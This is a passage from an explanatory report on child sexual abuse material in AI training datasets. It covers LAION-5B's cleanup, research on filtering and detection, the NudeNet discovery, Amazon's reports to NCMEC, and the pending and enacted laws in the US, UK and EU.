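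*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports the first such test, which compared more than 20 automated ways of finding pictures of children in large collections. The best method found 94% of the pictures, and the most accurate methods needed a lot of computing power. In a dataset with 100 million pictures of children, a detector that found 94% would miss 6 million.

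The team then trained image generators from scratch on two public collections, with and without the filter. Because they could not lawfully test for CSAM, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge whether the pictures showed one. They measured safety by how many attempts a user would need. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

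1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r = 0.2, for example, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 89% of the time. A filter that only lowers r somewhat therefore delays a patient user slightly, and it would have to make r extremely small to protect a model.

The filters did little to stop users from getting the stand-in picture. Koltermann (2026) reported in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* that a user needed at most 12 attempts to get it with high probability, up to about ten more than with an unfiltered model. The children in the filtered models' pictures did look at least six years older. Creţu and colleagues concluded that filtering gives limited protection to closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service, and none to open models, whose weights anyone can download and change. Even after perfect filtering, users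 could put the missing concept back into an open model.

Filtering also had side effects. The filtered models generated playgrounds poorly, and prompts for a mother produced noticeably older women, without the babies that often appeared in the unfiltered model's images.

A child with glasses is an ordinary subject, so the results may not carry over exactly to a combination that is much rarer in lawful pictures. The training collections were also far smaller than LAION-5B. Still, the experiment makes it seem unlikely that cleaning LAION-5B better would by itself have made an open model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 safe. Checking for known CSAM is still worthwhile for the victims' sake, and for closed models, filtering the training data can work alongside the company's checks on requests and outputs.

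Researchers have begun to look for ways to test models without generating images. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari et al., 2026), a study by MIT, Boston University and Thorn, describes a method that uses a model's internal responses to random noise to detect whether someone has adapted it to produce CSAM. The study found that the method worked reliably on three image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5. The method detects deliberate changes that users make to a finished model, so it cannot measure how a few hundred pictures in the original training data affected Stable Diffusion.

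## The cleaned dataset and the dispute over scraped data, 2024 to 2026

On 30 August 2024, after LAION-5B had been offline for eight months, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 5.53 billion pairs of links and captions. 404 Media put the word "cleaned" in quotation marks in its headline and drew mainly on LAION's announcement. It also quoted Jenia Jitsev, LAION's scientific lead, who had written that the new list was free of links to suspected CSAM known to the IWF and C3P. That claim covered only material the two organizations had already identified.

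### What LAION removed

Between February and April 2024, the IWF and C3P gave LAION 16.2 million hashes, almost all of them exact hashes of images. Thiel supplied another list. LAION compared both sets with the hashes it had computed for its own dataset in early 2023, so nobody had to open a link or look at a picture.

| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
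| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Links removed after matching | | 2,236 |

The three match counts add up to 2,861, 625 more than the 2,236 links LAION removed. The counts probably overlap, since C3P had checked Stanford's finds and many pictures would have been on both lists. LAION said the removed links included all 1,008 that Stanford had reported as validated.

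LAION then deleted far more than the matches. For the "research" version, it removed about 65 million entries that had both an unsafe score above 0.95 and text flagged as suspicious by child-protection bodies' keywords. For the "research-safe" version, it removed all entries with a score above 0.45, about 176 million. Neither figure fully explains the new total. Subtracting 65 million from 5.85 billion leaves about 5.79 billion, and LAION gave no reason for the difference.

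LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had included in a list of 399 because the photos might reveal private information about children. Anyone who wants either version must now state an affiliation and agree to use it for research.

### Whether 2,236 is an upper bound

LAION called 2,236 a "strict upper bound" and wrote that the number refuted claims of many thousands of links. It is an upper bound on the live links in LAION-5B that matched the lists LAION held in July 2024, and many of the 2,236 were probably dead by then. LAION's own figures show that it is not an upper bound on all the CSAM in the dataset.

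The C3P and IWF lists together accounted for at most 1,147 links. At least 1,089 others, almost half of the total, came from Thiel's list alone. Some of these may have been false alarms, because C3P had not confirmed everything Thiel suspected. Others were probably altered copies of known pictures, which exact hashes miss, or pictures that no organisation had listed yet. Stanford had searched only about half a percent of the dataset for such images, and LAION did not run a perceptual check on the rest.

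At least 1,400 of Thiel's hashes matched nothing, and LAION did not explain why. If those files had changed since LAION computed its hashes, the matching would have missed their links, although the wider deletion may have removed them.

LAION also estimated that about 1,228 of the links were dead. It subtracted Stanford's 1,008 live links from 2,236, reasoning that Stanford had used the same information from C3P. But 522 of the 2,236 links were not on Thiel's list, so Stanford had probably never checked whether they worked. Thiel's guess that the true total was two to five times what he had found remains plausible, and 2,236 is 2.2 times the validated count.

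Finding abuse images that are not on a list of known material requires a classifier. OpenAI released one on 16 November 2026, trained with help from NCMEC and free to approved organisations. In a test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Reviewers at fal, an early user, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.

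Rodriguez and colleagues reported that the classifier caught about 61% of the CSAM in which the child was tagged as Black, compared with 85 to 90% for the other racial groups. They expected other companies' classifiers to have similar gaps.

A web-scale dataset is also a harder setting than a stream of uploads, because CSAM is so rare in it. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of 3,000 abusive images and wrongly flags only one harmless image in 10,000. In a dataset the size of LAION-5B, it would produce:

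correct flags: 0.9 × 3,000 = 2,700

false flags: 5,850,000,000 / 10,000 = 585,000

Fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct, and someone with legal permission would have to check every flagged image. OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST offers a free tool for both tasks, but a small volunteer group would still need people to review the images.

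### Can a scraped dataset be repaired?

Thiel had begun his study hoping it would be enough to remove the illegal links. He came to think this was dangerous, because the sites that host datasets record every change. Deleting a few thousand links would create a public log of exactly those links, he told Hendrix. 404 Media raised the same worry in December 2023, calling the difference between the old and new versions a potential "roadmap". By then, Thiel thought the LAION datasets "kind of just need to be scratched", with perhaps some copies kept for research.

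LAION's mass deletion deals reasonably well with Thiel's fear of a change log. Anyone who compares the old list with the new one gets tens of millions of links, of which about one in 29,000 had matched a hash. Research groups can use the same comparison to clean their own copies without learning which links were illegal.

The cleanup does less about copies of the original dataset already in circulation. LAION urged every laboratory to switch to Re-LAION-5B or delete the removed entries, but it could not force them to. The cleanup also covers only images identified by a certain date, so a picture that C3P first identified in August 2024 may still be in the cleaned version.

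Thiel had asked for more than deleted links. He told Hendrix that any dataset still in use needed substantial changes to its contents, such as leaving out explicit pictures, pictures of children, or works whose artists had objected. The research-safe version goes some way towards leaving out explicit pictures, but it still includes ordinary pictures of children. The experiments by Creţu and colleagues suggest that removing even most of those would give an open model little protection.

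LAION conceded one of Thiel's main points, that automatic filters alone could not keep CSAM out of data on this scale. It recommended that anyone building a dataset from the web first get hash lists from expert organisations.

### Open datasets, closed datasets and the taking itself

Stanford could examine LAION-5B because LAION had published it. Thiel expected some people to treat his findings as a case against open models, but he disagreed. He suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees, and he wanted their training data open to public audit too. LAION similarly argued that an open dataset lets anyone look for faults and help fix them.

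Publishing a dataset allows such an audit but doesn't guarantee one. NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to build nudity detectors. It had been available on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data, since June 2019. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) announced that it had found nearly 680 pictures in the dataset that it knew or suspected to be CSAM or other harmful material showing minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims, according to its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. C3P searched only for material it already knew.

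That is about one picture in 1,000, compared with one confirmed image in 5.8 million links in LAION-5B. The rates are not directly comparable, because C3P counted a broader category and NudeNet consisted largely of sexual pictures, some of them from pornography sites. NudeNet also contained the pictures themselves rather than links, so everyone who downloaded it received them. C3P found more than 250 academic works that had cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the pictures.

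404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* covered the announcement, and Mark Russo, the independent app developer whose tip had started C3P's investigation, responded to the story. Russo had unpacked NudeNet in his Google Drive to test a nudity detector. Google suspended his account on 31 July 2025, which cut him off from 14 years of email and the services his apps ran on, and rejected two appeals. Russo reported the dataset to NCMEC and C3P, and Academic Torrents removed it after C3P complained.

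Google restored the developer's account only after a reporter asked about it, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*. The company said its review should have recognised that the upload was not malicious. NudeNet had been public for six years, yet the material was discovered only because one user accidentally set off Google's scanner. Google's treatment of him gives others little reason to report what they find.

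Lloyd Richardson of C3P objected to how the data was collected, which neither openness nor cleaning can fix. "A bunch of things were blindly stolen," he told 404 Media in 2023, and people were now applying "Band-aids" to something that should never have happened. 404 Media also reported that when a German photographer asked LAION to leave out his pictures, LAION billed him $979 for what it called an unjustified copyright claim.

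C3P nevertheless helped LAION clean the dataset. The two positions are compatible because removing known images helps victims whether or not anyone should have collected them. But Richardson's objection applies equally to closed datasets, and an audit would not resolve it.

Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, faulted the research community's gatekeepers. The NeurIPS conference gave the LAION-5B paper an award although reviewers had raised severe ethical concerns. Its ethics reviewers recommended acceptance partly because they expected the dataset to circulate anyway. For closed models, Gupta suggested zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a company prove to an auditor that its training data contained no known CSAM without revealing the data. Such a proof would cover only images already on lists of known CSAM.

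### Amazon's reports

Amazon's training data is closed, but the company searches it before use. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026), Amazon found and reported hundreds of thousands of items during 2025 that it believed included child sexual abuse, and it removed them before training. LAION had not made such a check against hash lists before releasing LAION-5B, but outsiders know much less about what Amazon found than about what LAION-5B contained.

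NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before, and the vast majority came from Amazon. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, said they contained almost nothing about where the material came from and were "inactionable". Amazon replied that it got the data from outside sources and did not have those details. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, the company also said it had deliberately set its scanner to accept loose matches, "which yields a high percentage of false positives". Without the number of false matches, the total cannot be used as a count of abuse images.

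Google and OpenAI had also found and reported possible CSAM in their training data. Meta and Anthropic said they had searched theirs, and Anthropic said it had found nothing to report. McNulty said the other companies had made few reports, but that those reports included details police could use.

Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports that NCMEC received in the first half of 2025, and said that none of its reports concerned generated images. For six months, many people had misunderstood what Amazon's reports were about. The New York Times had published the total in July 2025 under a headline about a flood of AI-generated abuse images. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn blamed the reporting form as well as Amazon. The form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for generated pictures, users'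 text prompts and old pictures found in training data.

Pfefferkorn's correction is right about Amazon's reports, which made up 78% of the total. She also wrote that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM, but the numbers do not establish that. The remaining 105,000 reports, filed in six months, still exceeded the 67,000 that all companies filed in 2024, and the form does not show how many involved generated images. NCMEC told her that a more detailed system was in early development, but that its reports would only be as good as the information companies chose to provide.

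### Who is answerable in law

404 Media's 2023 reporting did not settle who is liable for the links and for the downloaded pictures. LAION says it distributes only links and metadata and is not responsible for what they lead to.

US law defines the illegal material as a "visual depiction", and Gupta argued that the weights of a model trained on CSAM probably do not count as one. He thought they should, because a model can memorise and reproduce pictures. He also wanted strict liability for releasing unvetted web-scale data, which would make publishers liable without proof of intent or carelessness.

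That would give dataset builders a strong reason to check for CSAM. It could also discourage them from publishing, since outsiders can search a public list for illegal links much more easily than a company's private collection.

A US Senate bill, the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, takes nearly the opposite approach. It would have a federal standards agency write a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting CSAM in scraped datasets. Developers who followed it would be protected from lawsuits over that work, unless they had been grossly negligent or worse. This addresses the fear that kept people from looking inside LAION-5B, but the bill would not require anyone to search a dataset.

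The STOP CSAM Act, another Senate bill, would make it a crime for online services to knowingly host child sexual abuse material and would let victims sue them. Civil-liberties groups have opposed it, warning that its terms are too broad and could undermine encryption. According to LegiList, as of May 2026 the STOP CSAM Act was waiting for a Senate vote and the first bill was in committee. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, showed only one enacted law, the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent.

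Britain legislated on AI models in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which makes it an offence to make, possess or supply anything, including software, "made or adapted" for creating child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. People who neither knew nor had reason to suspect what they had are not guilty of possessing or supplying it. According to the UK government's factsheet on the act (2026), the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who adapt models for abuse. A general image generator such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 would therefore probably fall outside it, whatever its training data contained. In late August 2026, the official text marked the offence as not yet in force.

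The European Union went further by amending its AI Act to ban AI systems that generate CSAM. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The version negotiators agreed in May covers systems made for that purpose and systems sold "without reasonable safety measures" against it, the Law Society of Ireland reported in *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the final version also covers more than purpose-built systems, with an exception where national law gives someone the right to create such material.

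No one has tested what counts as a reasonable measure for a model that anyone can download and alter. Filtering the training data may help a developer meet the European standard, but a model does not break the British or European rule merely because it was trained on CSAM.
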